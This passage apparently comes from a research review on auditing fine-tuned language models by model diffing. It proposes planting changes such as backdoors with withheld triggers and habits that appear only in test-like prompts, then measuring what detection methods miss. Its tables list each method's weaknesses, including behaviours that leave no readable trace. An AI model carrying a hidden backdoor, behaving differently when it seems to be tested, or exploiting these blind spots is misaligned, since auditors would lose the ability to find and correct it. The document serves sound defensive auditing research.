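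On models and categories it had not seen in training, the adapter was right 56.3 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common answer in the training data would have scored 48.4 and 51.0 per cent, respectively. The adapter did better on familiar categories, so it can be much less accurate beyond the planted examples.

Activation oracles, like the one Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, do not need a new training set for every tuned model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers train the oracle on about a million examples from a base model and apply it unchanged to versions tuned from that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a tuned version instead can develop blind spots for specific concepts.

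Oracles also did worse on the imitating models of Szablewski and colleagues. An investigator using oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned it by imitation.

### Measuring what a method misses

The criteria of Kempf and colleagues apply only to differences that a method reports. To measure what the method misses, researchers need pairs of models with known differences. They could introduce each kind of change and confirm that it is present before running the diff.

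| Kind of change | How to plant it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing feature used more | Strengthen a known feature by half wherever it is active | The feature keeps its direction and its effect under steering |
| Existing feature used at different moments | Train a model to recommend a second opinion on legal questions instead of medical ones | The overall rate stays the same but the contexts change |
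| Diffuse change | Add small shifts along several hundred feature directions | Removing any ten shifts barely alters the behaviour |
| Context-dependent disposition | Train a habit that appears only in prompts that look like tests | The habit is common in those prompts and rare in others |
| Untriggered behaviour | Plant a backdoor and keep its trigger out of the comparison data | The trigger works when researchers supply it |

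Editing a model directly gives more control over the change, but ordinary training may produce messier changes. Researchers should therefore plant some of the changes with reinforcement learning. The arithmetic-puzzle models of Krishnamurthy and colleagues would be a good start, because those models learned through reinforcement learning when to reason forwards and when to reason backwards.

Each change also needs to be made at several strengths, to show how small a change a method can detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, TinyChange, with 58 variants of a model at five levels of modification.

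Testing a method on pairs of models without the planted change shows how often it raises false alarms. The easiest control compares a model with an identical copy. A stricter one compares models that had similar training without the hidden behaviour, as in Bulut's 320 clean updates. Without these pairs, a method that reported a difference every time would have a low miss rate and no recorded false alarms.

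The test also needs enough pairs. A method that finds all 20 planted changes could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5 per cent at the same confidence level requires 59 successes with no misses.

When a method reports latents, researchers should compare their effect with that of random latents that activate as often and as strongly. Verbal descriptions need a different baseline, such as how often the results for a model with one quirk appear to reveal another quirk it does not have. Szablewski and colleagues checked this for some of their methods.

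In a real audit, nobody knows the full list of changes, but researchers can still measure how much of a behavioural difference their findings explain:

share explained = (rate with reported latents − rate with random latents) / (tuned rate − base rate)

Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 per cent of the base model's responses and 50 per cent of the tuned model's. Adding the reported latents to the base model raises the rate to 26 per cent, and adding matched random latents raises it to 14 per cent. The reported latents then explain (26 − 14) / (50 − 10) = 30 per cent of the difference, leaving 70 per cent unexplained. Constructive model diffing reports a similar share for reasoning models, without subtracting the random effect. The calculation cannot reveal behaviours that researchers do not already measure.

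Published benchmarks cover parts of this design. *AuditBench* plants 14 behaviours, including one that depends on who is asking, in several ways, but all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues' models show each quirk at matched rates across seven training recipes. Bulut's study has the most thorough controls, but it covers only a few kinds of backdoor, mostly in one very small model. None of the three plants a behaviour with RLVR or includes a change known to be diffuse. In tests of dictionary-based diffs, Kassem and colleagues compared identical copies of a model, and Fujisawa and Kondo used base-against-base comparisons and random ablations.

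Until a benchmark covers all four kinds of change, auditors can choose checks by what each one measures. Changed use of existing features has two rows in this table because the two cases need different checks.

| Kind of change | Checks that can detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing features used more or less | Activation rates and strengths from one shared dictionary; comparison of the models' text | The dictionary may lack the feature, and small changes may not show in the text |
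| Existing features used at different moments | Overlap between the tokens where each model uses a feature; activations near divergent predictions; constructive model diffing | Formatting differences can hide the important decisions |
| Small shifts across many components | Main directions of the activation difference; logit diff amplification; swapping blocks of layers | These may show the overall effect but not the mechanism |
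| Dispositions that show only in some contexts | Separate diffs for test-like and ordinary prompts; amplification on both; activation oracles | Researchers have to guess the context, and oracles can give false alarms |
| Behaviours that the comparison data never trigger | Weight reading; adapters that describe an update; Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens; monitoring in use | The behaviour may leave no readable trace, and an attacker may be able to hide it |
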